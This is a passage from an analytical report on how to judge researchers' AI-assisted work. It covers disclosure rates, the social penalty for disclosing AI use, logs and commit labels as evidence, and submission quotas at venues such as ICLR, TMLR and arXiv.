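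Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe the same problem in peer review. A reviewer who writes a full assessment and has a model correct the English has followed most venues' rules. One who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot has broken them, even if they write every word of the review themselves. Yet a detector would be more likely to flag the first reviewer. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest combining the text with other evidence, such as disclosures, edit histories and logs from approved tools, and giving the accused a way to contest the finding. A sufficiently complete log could show directly what someone did, so nobody would have to infer it from the prose.

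### Rejecting papers for careless errors

ICLR used detectors more cautiously to enforce its 2026 rules on undisclosed AI use and invented references. It said in November 2025 that detectors would only flag papers for area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews, to examine. The organisers would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence of a violation.

A false alarm at ICLR therefore took up some of a chair's time but did not by itself get a paper rejected. An invented reference is also much better evidence than a score, because anyone can look for the cited work, and a wrongly accused author can produce it. In practice, this approach is better at catching carelessness than concealment, because a careful author who hides heavy AI use may leave no such errors.

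arXiv has taken a similar approach with a harsher penalty. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples were invented references and comments that a chatbot had left in the text, such as an instruction to replace the numbers in a table with real ones. Authors may still use AI. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal.

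Dietterich also said that after the one-year ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work only in some cases. It typically lifts this restriction after three such papers.

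The ban can also affect coauthors, because arXiv usually holds everyone on the byline responsible. One person who adds an unchecked bibliography can put the whole group at risk. arXiv makes an exception for anyone listed without their consent. If a paper claims to come from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv lets the collaboration find and discipline whoever posted it, but may also suspend that person itself.

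Some researchers think arXiv's one-year ban is too harsh for a first offence. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud, welcomed it as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or low-quality papers. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that arXiv could enforce it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Judging every case and appeal may overwhelm staff, but pursuing only a few would leave careless authors with little to fear.

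Richardson's objection is about numbers, and arXiv's submissions have grown since he made it. But the threshold seems well chosen, because it requires no judgement about style and doesn't penalize honest users of AI. It can't detect fabricated data or a false argument in a fluent paper, though, so a paper that passes has met only a very low standard.

Most authors can easily avoid the ban by having one person open every cited work before submission, confirm that it exists and supports the claim, and note the date of each check. This takes a few hours for a typical paper.

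### Version history

Authors can write the text in an editor that saves old versions, or keep the files in Git, a program that records each set of changes to a project. They should save a labelled version before first using a model on the text, after each major AI edit, and at submission. NeurIPS asked for roughly these checkpoints.

Version histories in the NeurIPS format suit people who write first and use AI later. In the student's project, an agent drafted the results section, so there is no earlier human version of it. She could show the two-page plan she wrote before the agent started, which is good evidence that the design was hers but doesn't show who interpreted the results. Her record would be much better if she had written even half a page about what she thought the results meant before asking for a draft.

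Someone can also fake a history by generating an argument in one window and typing it into another, with pauses and corrections. This takes longer than pasting, so it may deter people who submit dozens of papers, but it won't stop a determined cheat. Evaluators should not treat a missing history as proof of anything either, since many people draft on paper or lose old files.

### Prompts and logs

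Agents can produce a log of the instructions they received, the commands they ran and the results. Authors should export this log and record the exact model version soon after each session, because the tool may not keep them. For experiments, the log should include failed and abandoned runs. The student's claim that she reported 18 of 41 runs is easy to check if the log includes all 41.

Logs can also show how well a person directed the agent, which a disclosure can't. If the student stopped the agent because it was counting crashed programs as cheating, the log would contain that exchange, and an employer might learn more from it than from the finished paper.

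But few people will read the log of a 20-hour session. A one-page guide to the main decisions, with the time of each, makes the log usable. Logs may also contain passwords, unpublished ideas or data about participants, so authors need to check them before sharing. And a log covers only the sessions someone chose to include. The student could have asked a different chatbot what to tell the agent, and the agent's log wouldn't show it.

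Payan and colleagues point out that such records take time for authors to maintain and for evaluators to inspect. Their supervised test of authors' understanding doesn't require a record of the process. People taking it have to spot a planted error, explain a choice that the paper doesn't justify, define a background concept and describe how the method could fail. Participants thought that searching questions about minor details gave the best evidence. But an author who understands a paper perfectly could still have fabricated its data, and an expert who had no part in it might pass. Payan and colleagues therefore say that a failed test should not by itself establish that someone broke a submission rule. An author accused of misconduct would want a log as well as a test, because the log records how the work was done and the test only measures understanding.

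### Labels on AI-written code

A commit is a saved set of changes in Git, with a message that describes it. Programmers often add standard lines to the end of the message, and some projects now use these to mark AI assistance.

The best-known rule is in *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the documentation for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify that they have the right to contribute the code. The submitter must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. A separate "Assisted-by" line discloses the AI's help. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the document shipped with Linux 7.0 and that the developer behind it had not committed to enforcing it.

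The original "Assisted-by" line named the tool and the exact version of the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), a Linux kernel developer, submitted a change to shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM". He argued that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and gave readers little or no useful information. Three other developers reviewed the change, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed it off. Another proposal on the kernel mailing list would have removed the requirement to credit AI tools.

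Brauner's argument is stronger for an operating system than for research. Kernel maintainers can judge a patch by reading and testing it, whichever model wrote it. Researchers need the model version to trace faults, but they can keep the short label in the commit and record the version in their logs.

Another common label is "Co-authored-by", which programmers originally used to credit a human colleague. Some coding agents, including Claude Code, can add it automatically with the model's name, and users can turn this off. The wording is unfortunate because almost no journal or conference would accept the model as an author. "Assisted-by" avoids that problem and, when used with a human sign-off, distinguishes the model that helped with the code from the person responsible for it.

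Neither label shows how much the model did. The label is the same whether an agent wrote 2,000 lines of a commit or corrected one. A missing label is even less informative, because people forget it, turn it off or paste in code from a chatbot. Anyone with a copy of a repository can rewrite its commit messages and dates before publishing it. Sending commits to a shared server every day makes this harder, because colleagues then have copies of the earlier versions.

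The student could commit the agent's code and her own corrections separately, so that a reader can compare them. Her claim to have read the code for detecting cheating is harder to support, because reading leaves no trace in Git. She could write a short note as she reads, listing the files, the date, the cases she tried and anything she asked the agent to fix. If she found a mistake, the commit that corrects it would be better evidence than the note.

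## Weigh what disclosure costs the author

A doctoral student with good notes and a clear commit history can back up an honest disclosure, but she may still worry that readers will think less of her once they know what the agent did. Only a small share of authors who use AI seem to disclose it. Experiments give them some reason to keep quiet, though most involved other kinds of work.

### How many authors disclose

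The most direct counts come from medical publishers that ask every author about AI at submission. JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, began asking in August 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues counted declarations of AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) up to May 2025. They later extended the count to more than 105,000 manuscripts. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reports that 3.3% of these disclosed AI use, with the rate rising from 1.71% at the start to 5.97% by October 2025.

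BMJ Group, a British publisher, made its question about AI use compulsory in April 2024. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues found 1,431 disclosures in 25,114 submissions to 49 of its journals that year (5.7%). Of the authors who disclosed, 87% had used AI to improve their writing, and only 15 people mentioned code. *Lexical Diffusion* reports that 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in one ophthalmology journal disclosed AI writing help between January 2024 and May 2026.

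Actual use is far more common. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated it from words that suddenly became popular after ChatGPT came out. For example, 50% of abstracts in December 2025 contained the word "these", whereas the earlier trend predicted 33%. Even if AI help always added the word, the extra 17 points had to come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, had AI help. The same calculation with large sets of such words gives a much tighter estimate that 89% of full papers had some AI help with writing by the end of 2025. In simulations, the method came within two percentage points of the true share, but it would overestimate AI use if people have started to write like chatbots on their own.

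An estimated 52% of 2024 papers had AI help, about nine times the share of BMJ submissions that disclosed AI use. The gap between use and disclosure may be smaller at JAMA Network if more of its authors are native English speakers. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries had AI help, about six times JAMA Network's latest disclosure rate.

In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195, of which six (3.1%) disclosed AI writing help. Before chatbots were popular, the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles, so some of the 195 are probably false alarms. But even if half were, only about 6% of the rest would have disclosed.

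He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, report an even wider gap, with only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 disclosing AI use. They estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers used AI for each one that disclosed it. The true ratio is probably lower, because they counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgments, and some publishers, such as Elsevier, ask for a separate declaration. They also found that AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy.

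Economists disclose AI use more often, and for different tasks. In *AI and the research assistant*, Fourie (2026) studied 24 series of working papers and found that about one in five papers disclosed AI use between July and October 2026. Four in five of the disclosures he could classify mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis. But only about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use.

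Many journals exempt grammar checks, so an author who discloses nothing may not be breaking a rule. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, says the criteria are unclear, and that authors may fear a polished manuscript will score lower if they disclose AI use. Some authors do hide AI use knowingly. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, in which 17% of mid-career respondents had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% had not but would be willing to.

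### What readers do with a disclosure

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann tested whether learning that someone used AI makes people trust them less. Trust fell 16% among students whose professor had used AI for grading and 20% among clients whose graphic designer had used it, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss, and neither did telling people that disclosure was compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

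*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people recruited online. In one, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 participants read about an employee who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the employee who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than one who had a colleague's help or none.

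The results were less one-sided when participants chose whom to hire. In another experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers, knowing that their pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was a digital task that clearly suited AI, and AI users had a slight advantage. A machine learning group that runs agents all day may therefore react differently to disclosure than the average online participant.

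The experiment closest to a coding job still found a penalty. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed reviewers identical code and varied only what they were told about how an engineer had produced it (*Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*). Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average. This is worrying for researchers because hiring committees are trying to judge competence. But if a model did some of the work, the code is weaker evidence of the engineer's own skill, so a lower rating isn't necessarily prejudice.

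None of these experiments had researchers assess a paper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) comes closer to peer review, but its reviewers were models. None of them lowered their ratings when a paper disclosed AI assistance, but some did when an agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did when AI had done all the work. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, found that participants did not distrust text they knew was AI-generated. The penalty for light AI use in a paper may therefore be small or absent, but a student whose agent ran all six experiments has more reason to worry.

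Evidence about real editors is thinner. MedPage Today reports that manuscripts rejected or withdrawn before review at JAMA Network were more likely to include a disclosure of AI use than those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. The disclosures may not have caused this difference, because authors from countries where English isn't an official language disclosed more often, and their papers may have fared worse for other reasons.

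A detailed disclosure could also reduce trust more than a vague one. In an experiment with news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, trust fell only after detailed disclosures, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred them. In *CreditMap*, detailed records of who contributed what to a research project raised trust by about half a standard deviation, but the reviewers were again models. Detail may be received better in a paper because researchers can use it to decide which experiments to rely on, while news readers can do little with details of how a journalist used AI. This has not been established, however.

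### Less credit for successes, full blame for errors

People who use AI seem to think they deserve more credit than observers give them. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 knowledge workers at a large technology company, not academic researchers. Each participant imagined writing something with a partner, either an AI system or a colleague, and divided the credit on a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

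| The partner's contribution | Average score for an AI partner | Average score for a colleague | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | 0.47 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | 0.14, not statistically significant |
| Wrote half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Wrote all the text | 2.05 | 2.70 | 0.31 |

He et al. count an r of 0.3 or more as moderate. On average, participants treated a colleague who wrote half the text as an equal author, but an AI system that did the same as a secondary author. They gave the credit withheld from the AI to the imagined human writer. One participant reasoned that the AI would never have written the article without a person's drive.

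Observers in the experiments by Reif and colleagues rated a worker lower after help from AI than after help from a colleague. Workers seem to expect this. In the first of those experiments, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and less competent, and were less willing to tell anyone they had used it.

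Authors who disclose AI assistance remain responsible for whatever the model produced, as JAMA Network's latest guidance repeats, according to NISO (2026). The student therefore gets less credit for the programming but still takes all the blame for the bug. This makes AI-assisted work less attractive to disclose, especially if the work is risky.

Suppose an author gains 100 points of credit for a sound paper and loses 200 for one with a serious error. If the chance of an error is 5%, the paper is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85 points on average. If disclosure reduces the credit to 90 points but leaves the penalty for an error unchanged, the average falls to 75.5, a loss of 11%. With a 20% chance of an error, disclosure lowers the average from 40 to 32, a loss of 20%.

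### Who loses the most

The evidence on gender is mixed. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for women. Reif and colleagues varied the gender, age and occupation of the employees they described and found no difference. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors and rated those who used AI as less warm and less competent, largely regardless of the doctor's demographics. An extra penalty for women may be specific to fields such as software engineering, where people already doubt women's technical ability. If so, it could apply to machine learning too.

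The only substitute for seniority in these experiments is age, and it is a rough one. Acar and colleagues found a larger penalty for older workers, but a 50-year-old engineer is in a different position from a professor with 100 papers. Reif told Dolan that the effects might be weaker when evaluators already know the person, which would favour established researchers. A professor's earlier work shows what they can do without AI, while a new doctoral student may have only AI-assisted papers.

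A solo author also has nobody to share the stigma with. Fourie points out that a team can write "we used AI" without saying who did, which spreads any stigma across the coauthors. A statement that names the person responsible for each AI task, as in the example of Ana, Ravi, Mei and Jonas, removes this protection. Evaluators who want such statements shouldn't punish Ravi for being the one who worked with the agent.

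Even if readers penalize everyone equally for disclosing AI use, people who write in a second language will lose more credit on average because they use AI more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries without a majority of native English speakers had AI help, about twice the 37% in mainly English-speaking countries. If every AI user disclosed and lost the same amount of credit, authors in the first group would lose about twice as much on average. Much of that loss would be for help with English, which has little bearing on their research.

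### When hiding AI use pays

An author who cares only about credit gains by hiding AI use when

*p* × *F* < *L*

where *p* is the chance that someone detects the undisclosed use, *F* is the penalty if they do, and *L* is the credit that the author would lose by disclosing.

Suppose the student's paper would earn her 100 points if readers thought she had worked without AI, and 90 if she disclosed the agent's work. The 10-point loss is close to the 9% loss that Acar and colleagues measured for engineers. If she hides the agent's work and someone finds out, she loses 200 points, because the venue rejects the paper and colleagues trust her less. With a 2% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 200 = 4 points, so she gains an expected 6 points by keeping quiet. Disclosure becomes the better choice if the chance of detection rises above 5%, the penalty rises above 500 points or the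 credit lost by disclosing falls below 4 points.

The penalty for hiding AI use includes lost trust as well as the venue's sanction. In an article on the University of Arizona's website, Schilke and Reimann say that being exposed later reduces trust even more than disclosing does. But authors who hide AI use carefully are less likely to be caught, so raising the penalty does more to deter careless ones.

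Most people also dislike lying. If hiding the agent's work would trouble the student as much as losing 7 points, she would disclose it, because 4 + 7 is more than 10. ICLR's request for a list of tasks done without AI helps because she would have to lie to hide the agent, rather than just stay silent.

### If everyone has to disclose

In the calculation so far, readers take silence to mean that the author didn't use AI. If they know how common undisclosed use is, authors gain less by staying silent. Suppose that 80 of 100 authors use AI and only eight disclose it. Readers can't tell the other 92 papers apart, but 72 of them (78%) had AI help. A reader who knows these figures would give each of them about 92.2 points, the weighted average of 90 for AI-assisted work and 100 for unassisted work. The student then gains only 2.2 points by hiding AI use, less than the expected sanction of 4.

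If a rule gets everyone else who uses AI to disclose it, readers will again assume that authors who disclose nothing worked without it, and a student who hides her agent will get the full 100 points.

| Situation | Credit if she discloses | Credit if she hides it | Expected sanction | Net gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few users disclose, and readers take silence to mean no AI | 90 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
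| Few users disclose, and readers know this | 90 | 92.2 | 4 | −1.8 |
| All other users disclose, and readers believe the rest | 90 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, but the penalty for a false statement is 500 points | 90 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

If the expected sanction is 4 points and readers are well informed, AI users do equally well by disclosing or hiding when 50 of them disclose and 30 hide. The papers with no disclosure then come from those 30 users and from 20 people who worked without AI, so readers give each one 94 points, 4 more than a paper that discloses AI use. A compulsory rule with weak enforcement would probably lead to a similar outcome, in which many authors are honest and a substantial minority hide their AI use and benefit from the others' honesty.

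Universal disclosure helps honest authors when they compete with each other. If two applicants both used agents and both say so, each has 90 points and neither is at a disadvantage. If only one says so, she is 10 points behind someone who worked the same way. Each applicant would still gain by being the only one to hide their use of agents, so the rule needs an expected sanction of at least 10 points, or readers who penalize disclosure less.

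Readers' reactions to disclosure may be easier to change than detection rates. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common, and they found it even among frequent AI users. But experiments by Reif and colleagues suggest the penalty can disappear when AI clearly suits the task. According to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, people also object much less to using AI for practical work such as coding than for social tasks.

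Fourie's results are another reason not to treat a disclosure as a sign of laziness. When he compared papers by the same economist, those that disclosed AI use credited 0.55 more research assistants on average and were about a tenth longer, with most of the extra length in appendices. This doesn't prove that AI made the projects bigger, since teams that keep careful records may be more likely to mention both their assistants and their AI tools. Either way, a committee that automatically deducts points for a disclosure will tend to prefer applicants who did the same work with AI but didn't disclose it.

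## Read a publication list

A publication list shows how many papers a candidate has published, where they appeared, and the candidate's place on each byline. Evaluators usually start with it because it is quick to read and hard to fake. It is still useful, but the number of papers has become much weaker evidence of skill, and evaluators have to read at least one paper to learn much from the rest of the list.

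### More papers by the same people

Some of the best figures from AI safety come from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, a meeting for researchers who study what goes on inside models. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (about 190), and account for a little over a quarter of the growth. The share of submissions from people who were first author on more than one rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

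The workshop's chairs ran every submission through Pangram, the AI-text detector that NeurIPS used for its position papers. Solo papers and papers by repeat first authors had more AI-like text than the average submission. The field has also grown, and the chairs did not try to separate the effects of that growth from those of AI tools.

Large conferences were growing well before agents could run experiments. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICLR received 11,603 submissions for its 2025 conference and 19,525 for 2026. A table that Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media lists 55,972 for 2027, more than for all earlier years combined, though that count may include abstracts that never became full papers.

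Committees should compare a publication list with others from the same year. Three first-author submissions in one year would have been unusual for a doctoral student in 2022, but by 2026 they may show only that the student has a good coding agent and submits papers readily.

### What authors do with the time AI saves

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how researchers' output changes after they start writing with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, dated each author's adoption by the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, and compared adopters with similar non-adopters. Adoption was associated with a 36% increase in papers on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (mainly social science).

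The increase was larger for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, from 43% on arXiv to 89% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 24% to 46%. Some of the extra papers probably come from good researchers who used to be slowed down by writing in English, so a committee that discounts every recent paper would be unfair to them.

The method may exaggerate the effect. Fourie points out that prolific authors cross any detection threshold earlier. Someone who writes ten abstracts a year gives a detector ten chances to flag one, so authors may look like adopters partly because they were already publishing more. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish causation. But their data end before agents could do much research, so the increase may be larger now.

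Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about prose is more useful to someone who skims papers. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The researchers worry that editors who can no longer rely on the prose will fall back on the author's reputation and institution, which hiring committees could easily do too.

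Some authors use the time for larger papers instead. Fourie found that papers disclosing AI use had more pages and research assistants, but almost all of the increase came from papers that used AI for work such as coding and data analysis. Those papers credited 0.68 more named assistants than the same economist's other papers, while papers that used AI only for writing credited no more than usual. These results depend heavily on a few series of working papers, so they may not hold elsewhere.

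Counting papers gives extra credit to an author who used the time AI saved to write a second paper, but not to one who used it to check the first more thoroughly. Counting acknowledgements is no better for judging assistants. As Fourie notes, an assistant might spend one year on a single paper and the next doing short tasks for three.

### What an acceptance means

Papers with less AI-like text still tended to do better in the workshop's peer review. In over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the organisers singled out as the best, Pangram flagged less than a quarter of the text. Rejected papers had the most AI-like text, and the other tiers fell in between.

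Part of this pattern comes from the procedure. The chairs used Pangram's scores for abstracts to decide which papers to consider for desk rejection, although one of them read every flagged paper before rejecting it. Reviewers may also have disliked AI-like prose even when the research was good. But a spotlight is probably better evidence than a plain acceptance, especially because the 2026 workshop had room for only about 200 posters and accepted other papers as virtual posters. A candidate who lists the workshop may have had a spotlight or a virtual poster, so it is worth checking which.

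Models also wrote some of the reviews. Pangram flagged at least some text as AI-generated in half of the workshop's 2026 reviews, and all of the text in 17%. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had at least one AI-generated review and one human-written review. Scores for these papers were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-generated reviews. Comparing reviews of the same paper is a good way to rule out differences in paper quality, but 24 papers is a small sample, and reviewers who let a model write for them may give generous scores anyway.

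A much larger experiment found no such effect. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports that ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either its ban on AI or its more permissive policy. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. However, the permissive policy allowed only limited help, and 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using a model anyway, so the two groups' behaviour differed less than the rules did. ICML also tested the effect on all kinds of papers, so both results could be right if AI-generated reviews are too generous mainly to AI-generated papers.

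Reviewers also miss errors that anyone could find. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, cites an independent analysis that found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. The NeurIPS board replied that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Jessica thinks conferences should treat invented references as seriously as invented results. The board is right that the experiments may be sound, but an invented reference is still good evidence of how carefully a candidate works. An evaluator can look up ten references in a few minutes.

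Rejections can be misleading too. In a comment on the same post, a reader quotes an email from AISTATS, a smaller machine learning conference. According to the email, the conference lowered its decision on a paper by one level if the author nominated to review for the conference had used a model to write reviews. This moved fifteen papers from poster to rejection.

### ICLR's limits on submissions

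For 2027, ICLR introduced two quotas:

- Nobody can be an author on more than 20 submissions.
- Nobody can be an author on more than one submission that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. An eligible reviewer is someone who has published at one of the main venues in machine learning, language processing, computer vision or robotics.

If authors are still over a quota at the deadline, ICLR desk-rejects their papers at random until everyone is within it.

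The second quota covers a group of papers that took up a lot of reviewing time. According to ICLR, about 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no eligible reviewer among their authors, and about 40% of those came from authors who had submitted several such papers. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of the group. They accepted the ones that reached full review at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, but they say many were excellent.

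The 20-paper limit will affect few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The organisers say they find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. But they set the limit that high because junior researchers often can't control how many papers their supervisor joins, and could have lost their own submissions if a lower limit had been introduced at short notice.

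The main objection to the one-paper limit is that it hurts newcomers. Unless a coauthor qualifies, a biologist with a strong record outside the listed venues can submit only one paper. The same applies to a student with three good papers that careless reviewers rejected last year. The limit also encourages gift authorship, which means listing someone as an author who did not contribute. A newcomer with five papers could submit all of them if an established researcher agreed to be listed on four.

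The organisers accept both objections but say that unlimited submissions would put a larger burden on everyone else, and that newcomers also benefit if reviewers have time to read their work properly. They are monitoring submissions for gift authorship, asking people to report offers of it and trusting senior researchers to refuse. The 20-paper limit also restricts how many papers one person can lend their name to.

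Their reply about newcomers seems fair, since someone with one good paper loses nothing. Their reply about gift authorship is weaker, because both people benefit from the arrangement and have little reason to report it. An evaluator should therefore be a little less impressed by a well-known coauthor on a newcomer's paper, and ask what the coauthor did.

ICLR could also choose more carefully which papers to reject. Suppose two professors are each on 21 submissions and share one of them. Rejecting the shared paper brings both within the limit, but a random choice will usually remove two papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) proposes an optimisation method for such cases and reports that it avoids up to 19% of desk rejections in tests on 11 years of ICLR data. This matters most to students, who can have a paper rejected because their supervisor signed too many others.

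If the figure of 55,972 is roughly right, ICLR's submissions nearly tripled despite the quotas, which limit what each person can submit but not how many people submit.

### TMLR's quota

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal that saw a 13-fold increase in single-author papers in one year, limits submissions with a rule that takes the number of coauthors into account. The rule comes from Shah (2026), *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*. Shah objects to ordinary quotas because a paper with five authors counts once against each of them, although it needs no more reviewers than a solo paper. Dividing the count equally among the authors would have the opposite problem, since a solo author who added nine names would use only a tenth of a submission.

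TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set the values for its version. Each author has a budget of 2 for the calendar year, and a paper with *a* authors costs each of them

f(*a*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2ᵖ + 1/3ᵖ + … + 1/*a*ᵖ)

TMLR wants someone whose papers all have nine authors to be able to submit nine a year. Each of those papers must therefore count as 2/9 of a unit, or about 0.22, which makes *p* about 0.54.

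| Authors on the paper | Cost to each author | Papers a year if all are this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 9 |

A researcher who submits a solo paper and a two-author paper has used 1.59 of their budget. The remaining 0.41 is enough for a five-author paper but not for another two-author one. TMLR accepts a submission only if every author has enough budget left, and desk-rejected papers still count against the budget. Reviewers and action editors, who handle submissions, get twice the budget.

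The rule still leaves some reason to add names. Shah uses a model of credit in which the first author of a paper with *a* authors gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*a*) of the credit. If *p* were 1, the share of an author's budget that a paper uses would fall as fast as the first author's credit, so adding names would gain them nothing. With TMLR's lower value, that share falls faster than the credit. Two solo papers give an author 2 units of credit, while nine papers with eight gift authors each give the first author 9 ÷ 2.83, or about 3.2. Shah acknowledges that adding names can increase the first author's credit when *p* is below 1. But if the same eight people were gift authors on all nine papers, they would use up their own budgets for the year, and few people would do this without getting something in return.

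arXiv's new limit is easier to avoid. Gault (2026) reports that, besides the limit of two papers a month, a researcher can have only three active submissions at once. telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, points out that the monthly limit applies only to the person who uploads the paper. Large collaborations can take turns, so solo authors will feel it most.

### Rejected papers in public

A publication list leaves out failed submissions, but those sent to ICLR become public. ICLR plans to announce its 2027 decisions on 9 December 2026 and then release the authors' names and the reviews for every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones. It has done this for years, and the organisers think it is especially valuable now because people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names on it.

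Other venues reveal less. TMLR keeps rejected papers online but lets the authors decide whether to reveal their names. The workshop's chairs suggest that more venues adopt ICLR's policy, and that venues could also publish detector scores and warnings about possibly invented references. People who repeatedly submit careless work would then get a reputation for it.

An evaluator can use the ICLR record to see how many papers a candidate submitted and how many the conference accepted. Three acceptances from four submissions suggest better judgement than three from 20. A single rejection means little, since ICLR accepted only 27% of submissions for 2026. Candidates who submit to conferences that hide rejections will also look more selective than they are, so the numbers are unsuitable for ranking people. An evaluator can learn more by reading the reviewers' criticisms and checking whether the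 next version of the paper dealt with them.

### How well publication records predicted success at MATS

MATS is a large AI safety research fellowship that matches fellows with mentors. An unsigned analysis of its data from May 2026 tested which parts of an application predicted mentors' later ratings of the fellows. MATS (2026) recommends that reviewers keep scoring publication records, which it calls the "most consistent signal across cohorts".

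The detailed results are less impressive. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds no feature that strongly predicted the scores in all three cohorts. Reviewers scored publication records in only two cohorts, so their consistency as a predictor is limited to those two.

MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives the most useful comparison. Human reviewers scored applicants to two cohorts on publication record, research independence, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Together, the four scores explained 16% of the variation in mentors' ratings among 86 fellows in one cohort and 18% among 59 in the other. In samples this small, four random numbers would explain about 5% and 7% by chance. The usual correction for this leaves about 12% in both cohorts. The analysis does not report how much publication record alone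 explained.

A simple automated alternative, in which a language model sorted each applicant's experience into three levels of expertise, did worse. The number of items at each level explained 5% and 6% of the variation, while three random numbers would have explained about 4% and 5%. MATS now uses a fuller automated scoring system, which was not part of this comparison.

Publication records also seem to help predict whether fellows publish later. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* combined all the available features and got AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts. The publication score contributed most in the two cohorts that had one, but the models for the two earlier cohorts did about as well without it. MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it, so the AUCs are higher than they would be for new applicants.

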